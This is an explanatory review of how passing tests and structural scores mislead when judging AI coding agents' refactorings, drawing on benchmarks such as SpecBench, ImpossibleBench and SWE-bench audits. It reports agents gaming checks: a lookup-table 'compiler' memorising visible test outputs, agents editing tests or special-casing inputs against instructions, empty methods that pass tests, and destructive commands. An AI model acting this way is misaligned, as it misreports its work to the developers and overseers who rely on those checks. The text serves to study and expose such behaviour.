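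Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also differed between models in ways the test scores don't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers judged more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 failed the grader less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code, and the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely changed.

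METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, although they knew the patches had passed a grader. The baseline acceptance rate for human work is also uncertain. It comes from 47 patches, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

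### When the agent can see the tests

Dristi and Dwyer's models never saw the tests, and neither do models on SWE-bench Verified. In daily work, though, an agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures and keeps editing until everything passes. The tests are then a target as well as a measurement, like the compiler errors in the repair loop.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what happens under this pressure. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a program from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for the data format JSON, at about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run one set of tests as often as it likes, and each of these checks a single feature. A second set, which it never sees, combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables,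 grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test does all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues then calculate

```
gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests
```

The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

In the most extreme case, a Codex agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler, and saved their outputs in a table. The 2,900-line "compiler" it wrote identified each test program by a numerical fingerprint and looked up the saved output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, because it could only return outputs already in the table.

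The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent generates many versions and favours those with the highest visible score, so it selected the table. An evaluator with only the visible results would have made the same choice. The equivalent for the invoice program would be a function that contains only the correct totals for the invoices in the test suite.

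Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't connect its parts produces the same gap as one that cheats. For a developer who relies on the visible tests, the practical result is similar.

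The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, however, since the fit has an R² of 0.21 and some large tasks divide more easily into separate parts. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several setups it grew as the search went on.

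When Zhao and colleagues also showed the agent tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. They suggest that such tests help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the feedback, but can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

### A compiler that accepted too much

Human supervision doesn't remove the problem if the tests leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance. The compiler passed all of GCC's "torture" suite, a widely used set of over 900 test programs that its developers had relied on. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones.

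Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted many invalid programs, which a C compiler must reject. One example is a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. Every program in the torture suite was valid, so passing it never required an error message.

The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler does on new tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, so they were not new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 66% of the other 149.

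Tests can also miss behaviour changes introduced by refactoring. If the old invoice program reports an error for a price of "abc" and the new one treats it as zero, the observable behaviour has changed, but a test suite with only valid invoices passes on both.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail on code that is right. OpenAI found many such tests when it examined the same benchmark that METR had used. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

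- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One task from the project pylint asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other function name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things that the description didn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three.
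- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The 362 tasks outside this group may also include flawed ones, though probably at a lower rate, since o3 solved them reliably.

METR's evidence points to a smaller problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 tasks, and judged that the grader had rejected valid work on only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether particular rejected patches were correct. A patch can fail a badly designed test and also be wrong. Neither figure establishes how many correct patches the benchmark rejects. METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI sells models that look better if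 the tests are at fault.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions, so passing a narrow test can partly reflect memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from training data about a later version of the software.

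OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later also audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are actually broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

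Some of these flaws make the tasks too hard to pass, and others make them too easy. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In other tasks, the tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The human engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

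### Stricter tests and their cost

Stricter tests let through fewer wrong patches but can reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* used the reference solutions to generate additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* revised or removed those tests. The remaining ones rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%. This suggests that the original tests let through many wrong patches, but some of the rejections would have been mistakes if the tests that depended on the reference solution had been left unchanged.

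A correct patch can fail because of how the evaluator runs the tests. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed a fault in the web framework Fiber and, as instructed, extended the project's tests. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines as the agent had, so the evaluation script couldn't insert it and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

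Narrow tests are a particular problem for refactoring, which changes the details they depend on. Suppose a test calls `round_to_cents` directly, and a programmer merges that function into another one. The test now fails and somebody has to rewrite it, even though every invoice stays the same. An evaluator who forbids changes to the tests will reject this refactoring, but one who allows them has to check that the rewritten test still compares the same amounts, because an agent could also make the test pass by having it check less.

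## Do structural scores show that the design improved?

Tests only check behaviour, so a refactoring can pass every test and leave the program as hard to change as it was. People often use structural scores to judge whether the design improved. The tools that compute these scores don't run the program, so code that no longer works can still score well.

### How tools compute the scores

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, it equals the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. This function for a shop's delivery charge has three decisions and therefore a complexity of 4:

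```
def delivery(order):
    if order.total >= 100:
        return 0
    if order.abroad:
        return 20
    if order.express:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Someone who wants a lower score can split it:

```
def delivery(order):
    if order.total >= 100:
        return 0
    return delivery_small(order)

def delivery_small(order):
    if order.abroad:
        return 20
    return delivery_home(order)

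def delivery_home(order):
    if order.express:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Both versions charge the same for every order. The maximum and average complexity per function both fall from 4 to 2. But a reader now has to follow three functions to find the charge for an express order, instead of reading down one list. The new version also makes a new mistake possible, because calling `delivery_home` directly for a foreign order gives the wrong charge. A team that added up the complexity of all functions would see the total rise from 4 to 6 and conclude that the code had become worse.

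Cohesion is how closely the methods of a class belong together. Tools usually estimate it from the data fields that the methods share, but different formulas can give conflicting results. Suppose two methods of a class use a list of prices and a third prints the customer's address, so one of the three pairs of methods shares a field. Someone then splits the address method into three methods that all use the customer record. Now four of the ten pairs share a field. The proportion has risen from 33% to 40%, which suggests better cohesion. An early version of LCOM ("lack of cohesion in methods") instead takes the number of pairs without a common field and subtracts the number with one. That score has risen from 1 to 2, which suggests worse cohesion.

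Researchers found such problems in real code well before AI agents. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues reported in 2012 that cohesion metrics often gave conflicting results for the same refactorings. In 2018, Pantiuchina and colleagues found that metrics often did not reflect improvements that developers said they had made. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta, 2026) cites a 2015 study of human refactorings that rarely found a clear relationship between refactoring and better metrics or fewer code smells.

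A code-smell count depends on thresholds. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) lists the default thresholds of CodeScene, a commercial analysis tool. CodeScene flags a function that has at least 70 lines, a complexity of at least 9, four levels of nesting or more than four arguments. Moving one line out of a 70-line function can therefore remove a smell from the count.

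CodeScene also combines the smells in a file and their severity into a score called CodeHealth, which runs from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). The evidence for CodeHealth is better than for most such scores. Hagatulah and colleagues cite studies in which files with low CodeHealth had more defects and took longer to change, although Borg, who works for CodeScene, co-wrote all of them. The developers in these studies weren't trying to raise the score, so the relationship may not hold for code written by an agent that tries to raise it.

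### An agent guided by the score that graded it

Hagatulah and colleagues tested an agent that could see the CodeHealth score of the code it was refactoring. They used 24,620 solutions to programming-contest problems, each a single file in C++, Java or Python with its own tests. The agent was the open-source program gptme, running the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. It refactored every file twice, starting from the original each time, and never saw the tests. In the basic condition, the researchers told it to improve maintainability without changing behaviour. In the guided condition, it could also request CodeScene's list of smells and the score, and they told it to keep refactoring and checking until no smells remained.

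The researchers called a refactoring effective if it compiled, passed all tests and raised CodeHealth by any amount. The table gives the figure for the basic condition first, then the figure for the guided one. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Share of all runs | C++ | Java | Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiles and passes the tests | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
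| CodeHealth rises | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| Both (effective refactoring) | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |
| CodeHealth rises, but the program fails | 13.0% → 26.8% | 13.3% → 27.0% | 8.6% → 16.9% |

Guidance raised the effective refactoring rate by 21 to 26 percentage points. It also roughly doubled the share of programs that scored higher on CodeHealth but no longer worked. With CodeHealth as the only measure, those broken programs would have counted as improvements, and the gain would have been 34 to 39 points.

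The agent made different edits when it could see the score. In Java, renaming variables fell from 41% of its edits to 16%, while Extract Method, which moves part of a function into a new one, rose from 6% to 45%. The number of functions over the length limit fell from 2,018 in the original Java files to 78. But the new functions needed data from the functions they came from, and the agent mostly passed it as arguments. The number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, compared with 2,823 in the basic condition. CodeHealth penalises functions with too many arguments, but the average score still rose.

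Hagatulah and colleagues say that the gains show improvement under CodeScene's rules, not in maintainability generally, because the same score both guided the agent and graded its work. They defend CodeHealth as a reasonable proxy and point out that a separate tool, RefactoringMiner, confirmed the shift towards structural edits. The agent's changes therefore weren't only cosmetic, but this doesn't show that the new structure is better, since splitting the delivery function would also count as Extract Method. Hagatulah and colleagues recommend that future studies guide the agent with one measure and grade it with another.

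The experiment has other limits. The guided agent had different instructions and a feedback loop as well as the score, so any tool that gave it feedback might have helped. The programs are short, and the model is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Guidance also used three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for, and it worked less well on files that started in poor condition.

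Connection failures may explain the fall in the C++ pass rate. In 575 of the 9,825 guided C++ runs, the connection to CodeScene's tool failed before the agent finished a refactoring, and the researchers counted these runs as failures. Without them, the guided pass rate would be about 63.5%, slightly above the basic one. But these failures were more common on larger and less healthy files, so excluding them also makes the remaining set easier. In Java, such failures were too few to explain the 8.6-point drop.

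### Other scores for the same edits

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) evaluates a refactoring system on several scores. The system runs the analysis tool PMD on a Java file and passes the smells it finds to a language model, which rewrites the file. The paper tests the system on 450 files from 15 open-source projects, with three recent models. The table shows the change in each total after refactoring. Higher values are better for the two indices at the bottom, and lower values are better for everything else.

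| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected smells | −68% | −73% | −68% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −1% | −21% | −7% |
| LCOM (lack of cohesion) | +3% | −42% | −18% |
| Maintainability index | −0.4% | +2.0% | 0.0% |
| Testability index | −6.0% | −3.0% | −2.3% |

The smell count, which the system was built to reduce, fell by about 70% for every model. The maintainability index, which combines several older measures, barely changed, and the testability index got slightly worse. Apart from the smells, the paper singles out only Gemini's reductions in complexity and LCOM as statistically significant. Waseem and colleagues warn against treating fewer smells as a proxy for better software.

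Gemini has the best figures in four of the five rows, but it also deleted the most code, which by itself removes smells and complexity. It removed public methods, which other parts of a project may call, from 71 of the 450 files, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Opus 4.8. Waseem and colleagues didn't put the new files back into their projects and run them, so nobody knows how many of these deletions broke something.

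Midolo and colleagues added a measure of readability. They gave 100 Python classes to gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, with a list of refactorings from Fowler's catalogue, and repeated this ten times. On average, 84% of the refactored classes passed their tests. The abstract reports fewer code smells, but according to the detailed results, the gains were mainly in style issues such as overlong lines, and design problems hardly changed.

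Midolo and colleagues measured readability with a model trained to predict how likely people are to find a piece of code readable. The average score fell from 0.62 to 0.60, and the score fell for 71% of the classes. They say the difference is not statistically significant, but the test they report could only detect an improvement. Their 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.038 to −0.010, which excludes zero, so the decline is probably real, though small.

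In one class for complex-number arithmetic, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.24. The original subtracts the real parts, then the imaginary parts, and names each result. The refactored version removes some repetition by passing a short unnamed function to a shared helper, but a reader has to look up the helper to learn what the four arguments mean.

Another class manages hotel bookings. The original check-in method has nested conditions and refuses a guest who wants more rooms than she booked. The model replaced it with a tidy method and four small helpers, but left out that check. A guest who booked two rooms can now check in to three, which leaves the program with a booking for minus one room. Leaving out the check also removes a branch, so the mistake helps lower the complexity score.

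Midolo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which no existing readability or complexity metric correlated strongly with how well developers understood code. So the drop in readability score from 0.62 to 0.60 is weak evidence that developers would struggle with the new code. The finding also weakens any claim that lower complexity makes code easier to understand.

### Did the requested refactoring take place?

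An evaluator can request a particular refactoring and check that it happened, instead of asking whether the design improved. The benchmark *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) does this with 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in 18 Java projects. Of these, 922 are single operations such as Extract Method, and 177 are compound, such as extracting part of a method and then moving it to another class.

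The model receives the method, its context in the project and the type of refactoring to perform. Its answer must compile and pass the project's tests. RefactoringMiner then compares the syntax trees of the old and new code, which represent their grammatical structure, to identify the refactorings that took place. These must include the requested one.

The two checks catch different failures. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the nine models in the main experiment, produced 554 answers that compiled and passed the tests, but 97 of them (18%) lacked the requested refactoring. Of the 674 answers that contained the refactoring, 217 (32%) failed to compile or failed a test. The remaining 457, or 42% of the benchmark, passed both checks. In a variant where one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, RefactoringMiner exposed some answers with empty methods that had passed all the tests.

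Xu and colleagues also gave 200 of the tasks to OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.1-Codex. It succeeded on 138 of 167 single operations (82.6%) but only 13 of 33 compound ones (39.4%). With so few compound tasks, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 25% to 56%. Most of the agent's failures were mismatched edits, where it did only part of the task or chose a different transformation. A different transformation might be just as good for the program, so 39.4% measures how well the agent follows precise instructions more than how well it improves code.

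This check measures the right thing for a developer who has already decided what to change, but it can't show whether the decision was sensible.

### Would a human have made the same change?

Comparing an agent's decisions with those of human developers might fill that gap. The crudest comparison is textual. Xu and colleagues also used CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are in wording and structure, to compare each model's answers with the developers' own code. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.584 and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B averaged 0.582, although Qwen completed only six of the 1,099 refactorings, so similarity to human code was almost no guide to success here.

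*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices instead of the text. It uses 100 large refactorings that human developers made in 87 open-source projects, changing about 90 files on average. For each refactoring, an AI agent wrote rules describing code patterns that should disappear and patterns that should replace them. In a shop's program, for instance, one rule might match prices that the code rounds on the spot, and another might match calls to a shared rounding function. A pattern that should disappear had to occur in the old code but not in the human's version, and the reverse held for a replacement pattern.

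The rules are meant to allow solutions that differ in detail. The agent that wrote them worked from the old code and a description of the change, without seeing the human's new code. A language model then removed rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a new class. On a small sample, a human expert agreed with 80% of its decisions, so some arbitrary rules probably remain.

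An agent's alignment score combines these rules with the project's tests. The best score was 69.6% when agents received a detailed description of the refactoring. In the other version of the task, they received only a vague hint of about 38 characters and had to decide what to change. GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% on this version, and Thillen and colleagues report that having it write a plan before editing raised its score to 15.1%. The best result with the vague hint, 20.6%, came from writing five plans and letting an evaluator with access to the human solution pick the closest, which isn't possible in real work.

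Agreement with humans is itself a proxy, and 7.9% doesn't mean that the agent chose badly in the other 92% of cases, because a 38-character hint leaves room for many reasonable refactorings. The original developer may have known which features were coming next, or what colleagues had complained about. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often a second developer with the same hint would make the same choice. That rate may be low, since METR's maintainers often rejected human patches that their own projects had accepted, and judging a finished patch is much easier than guessing an unseen one.

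The human refactorings may not have been good either. Thillen and colleagues selected them for their size and with the help of a language model's ratings, not for making later work on the projects easier.

But some of the gap is plainly the agents' fault. In one task, the hint was to improve internal organisation and naming, but an agent only corrected typos in class names. Other agents ran destructive commands and left the code broken. These examples are more informative than the percentage because people can see what went wrong without the human solution. Planning nearly doubled the score, which suggests that GPT-5.2 can recognise bigger improvements but tends not to look for them.

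Thillen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark could help train agents towards human preferences. Such training could make the proxy less reliable, because an agent could learn which kinds of large refactoring are common in popular projects and apply them wherever a hint allows, even where the code doesn't need them.

### Scores over a series of changes

People improve a program's structure mainly to make the next change easier, so a more direct test is to keep changing the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In each problem, an agent writes a small program and then extends its own code to meet one new requirement after another, for three to eight steps in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other programming languages. An agent that writes its search specifically for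 Python has to rework it to support the next language.

After each step, hidden tests check the program, and two structural scores measure the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex:

```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
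```

A function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. If the rest of the program has a mass of 28, all of it in simpler functions, erosion is 72%. Splitting the large function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, reduces erosion to zero, even if the split is awkward. The agents never saw these scores, so they had no reason to split functions just to lower them.

Erosion rose over the series in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. None of the 15 models completed a problem without failing a test. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. The agents' code had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the verbosity of 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison is rough, though, because the agents started from nothing and weren't asked to write clean code.

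It is harder to say whether the scores predict trouble. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification spells out, at almost the same share of steps (66.8% and 67.3%), though their average erosion differed (0.49 and 0.75). GPT-5.5 passed the full set of tests at 14.8% of the steps and Claude Opus 4.6 at 9.7%, as one would expect if lower erosion helps. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing these two can't establish the cause.

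Orlanski and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect with an experiment in which they told the agents to pay attention to code quality. The code was cleaner at the start, by up to a third according to the abstract, but by up to 62% for erosion and 35% for verbosity according to the results section. It then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instructions. Each step cost 12% more on average, and the share of correct results fell by 2.3 percentage points.

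In this experiment, the agents with cleaner code didn't find the later steps easier, at least not enough to show in the tests. They should have if erosion and verbosity measured what makes code hard to extend. However, the instructions may have distracted the agents from the task and hidden a benefit, or eight steps may be too few for good structure to help.

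## Under what conditions do these measures mislead?

A successful build or a passing test suite is a less reliable sign of refactoring quality under five conditions, which often occur together. For example, an agent working on a neglected old program may write its own tests and keep editing until they pass.

### The party being scored can alter the measure

An agent that can edit the tests, the build settings or the list of migrated files can improve its result either by doing the work or by changing the measure. Changing the measure, a case of causal Goodhart, often takes less effort. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

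In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts by giving them tasks with no honest solution. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one version they altered a single expected value, as if a test for the invoice program expected one item at 0.335 to cost 0.35. In the other they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that were flawed, so every pass came from a shortcut.

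GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with an altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with an altered value. Claude and Qwen models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing a special case for the tested input, returning an object that counts as equal to any value, or counting calls so that the same call returns a different result the second time.

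Making the tests read-only stops agents from editing them but doesn't prevent other ways of cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates come from 2025 models on impossible tasks, and an agent that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat. But a real migration can also leave an agent without an honest way to pass, for example when a test depends on a library that no longer works. A well-protected grader helps. Shortcut attempts were common on the 20 tasks *SWE-Marathon* audited, but no attempt earned any reward.

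### Attempts repeat until the measure passes

Suppose that each attempt at a task has a chance c of being right and passing the tests, and a chance w of being wrong and passing anyway. If an agent makes fresh attempts until one passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is right is

```
c / (c + w)
```

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so retrying can't make a passing result more trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument and identifies proof checkers as the exception. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so w is zero and retrying does no harm.

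Across many tasks, retrying makes the accepted results worse on average, because hard tasks need more attempts. In an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, 90% of attempts at an easy task are right and the tests reject the rest. On a hard task, 2% of attempts are right, 8% are wrong but pass the tests, and the tests reject the other 90%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks that pass | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
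| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 84 |
| 2 | 118 | 103 | 15 | 88 |
| 10 | 165 | 113 | 52 | 61 |
| No limit | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

With unlimited attempts, the pass rate reaches 100%, but the share of passing results that are correct falls from 92% to 60%. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, when they checked solutions against a much larger set of tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when attempts cost nothing, and it could be zero for a weak model whose errors do serious harm.

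Weaker models also had a higher rate of wrong solutions that passed. Some could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however often they retried. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in larger programs, where strong and weak models scored nearly the same on the visible tests but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover a repair loop. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%.

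### The checks are blind where the change is risky

A test suite can run 80% of a program's lines but miss every line in a recent change. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines how well existing tests protect code around recent changes. The study put small faults, such as an altered constant or a reversed comparison, into the functions involved in 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The projects' own tests caught 59% of the checkable faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas.

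Some of the uncaught edits may not change behaviour, so the researchers had a language model try to write a test that could tell each one from the correct code. Of the edits that some test can detect, the existing suites missed 22% in SciPy, 26% in Qiskit and 79% in pandas.

These figures are probably worse than average, because the study included only pull requests whose changes the existing tests did not fully cover. The pandas figure comes only from the library's input and output code. The study also excluded changes to more than five code files. Most of those changes were refactorings, so the study provides little evidence about large refactorings.

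Faults can also depend on rare values or repeated calls. tomassetti.me's *AI RPG Migration Can Compile and Still Break Business Logic* describes moving payroll programs from RPG, an old business language, to Java. By default RPG cuts off surplus decimals, so a Java version that rounds them gives different results only when the dropped digits aren't zero, and tests with ordinary amounts pass on both. Some RPG programs also keep their variables between calls, and a test that calls the program once can't show whether the Java version does the same. The company that published the page sells migrations, so it has an interest in the warning, but anyone can check these examples.

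Tests can run the risky code without adequately checking its results. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, reports that agents wrote comprehensive tests that often passed on deliberately broken code. For a function that manages a mailbox, the reference tests delete messages and check that the number falls from three to one, so they fail if the function does nothing. The agent's tests ran the same function but did not check whether it worked. Agents also rarely tested what should stay unchanged, which is what tests of a refactoring most need to check.

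### The checks derive from the changed code

Suppose an agent refactors the invoice program and then writes tests for it. The new code returns 1.01 for three items at 0.335, so the agent writes a test that expects 1.01. The test passes and coverage rises. Anyone who later restores the correct total of 1.02 will get a failing test.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens, using faults that the existing tests missed but that some test could detect. For each fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between the two. The model wrote a test, and the researchers ran it on the faulty and correct versions.

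| What the generated test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes only on the faulty code, locking in the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, revealing the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code has a fault, this rule discards every test that would have revealed it. Of the tests kept, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) would fail if the fault were fixed.

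The researchers followed these tests through later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still protected against their fault at the end. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

All these tests describe code with a known fault, so the percentages show what happens after a mistake, not how often generated tests are wrong in general. The faults were artificial, the model was small, and nobody reviewed the tests. Still, the set-up is common. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) found that 75% of 20 methods for generating expected results with language models put the program under test in the prompt.

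A model can instead write expected results from a description of what the program should do. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with five models on ten real bugs, without showing the models any code. Their expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with what the program did. Ma calls the study a pilot. The method suits new code better than refactoring, because a correct refactoring has to preserve what the old program does, even where that departs from its written requirements.

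### The code is hard to change safely

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) examined whether refactoring breaks tangled code more often than clean code. The researchers selected 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each with 60 to 120 lines and at least one code smell. All of them passed their tests before refactoring. About half were "healthy", scoring at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, and the rest scored lower.

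Five mid-sized open models refactored every file once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refactored 1,000 of the files, both alone and inside the agent Claude Code. A refactoring counted as broken if any test failed afterwards.

| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, less healthy code | Lower risk in healthy code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% | 24% |
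| GLM-4-32B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (not significant) |

For the five open models, the risk of breaking the code was roughly 15% to 30% lower in healthy code. The samples for Sonnet and Claude Code were smaller, so their results don't show that stronger systems are unaffected by code health. Sonnet's true risk in healthy code could be anywhere from 39% lower to 12% higher. Claude Code's break rate was low partly because it often only renamed variables and tidied the formatting.

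Borg and colleagues then tried to predict which refactorings would break, using CodeHealth, the number of lines and the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text of a file, so a high value means low confidence. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three for all five open models. However, given one refactoring that broke and one that didn't, even the three combined ranked them correctly only about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

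The comparison with length is also unfair, because every file had between 60 and 120 lines, which left little variation in length. According to the paper's summary, CodeHealth carries roughly three to ten times as much predictive information as the other two measures, but in its results the ratio for perplexity ranges from 1.4 to 7.3. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth. The result is good enough to decide which parts of a program deserve more review, but not to predict what will happen to a particular file.

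Difficult code also makes a passing test less informative. If a share p of changes alters behaviour and the tests miss a share m of those, then

```
share of passing changes that are wrong = p·m / (1 − p + p·m)
```

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a refactoring is correct in less healthy code, even when the tests catch the same share of faults there. Suppose they miss a fifth of faults in both healthy and less healthy code. If 20% of changes to healthy code alter behaviour, 4.8% of the changes that pass are wrong. If 28% of changes to less healthy code alter behaviour, 7.2% of those that pass are wrong, which is 1.5 times the rate in healthy code. Agents may add to the problem over time, since Orlanski and colleagues found twice as much structural erosion in code that agents had repeatedly extended as in human projects.

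### Evaluators and the missing attempts

Comparisons of refactoring tools use rates, and a rate depends on which attempts it excludes. Suppose two tools each attempt the same 100 refactorings.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Compile | 60 | 90 |
| Preserve behaviour | 45 | 63 |
| Success among those that compile | 75% | 70% |
| Success among all attempts | 45% | 63% |

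Dropping the attempts that don't compile raises tool A's success rate from 45% to 75% and puts it ahead of tool B, even though tool B did 18 more refactorings correctly. A researcher may drop those attempts in good faith, because they leave no program to test.

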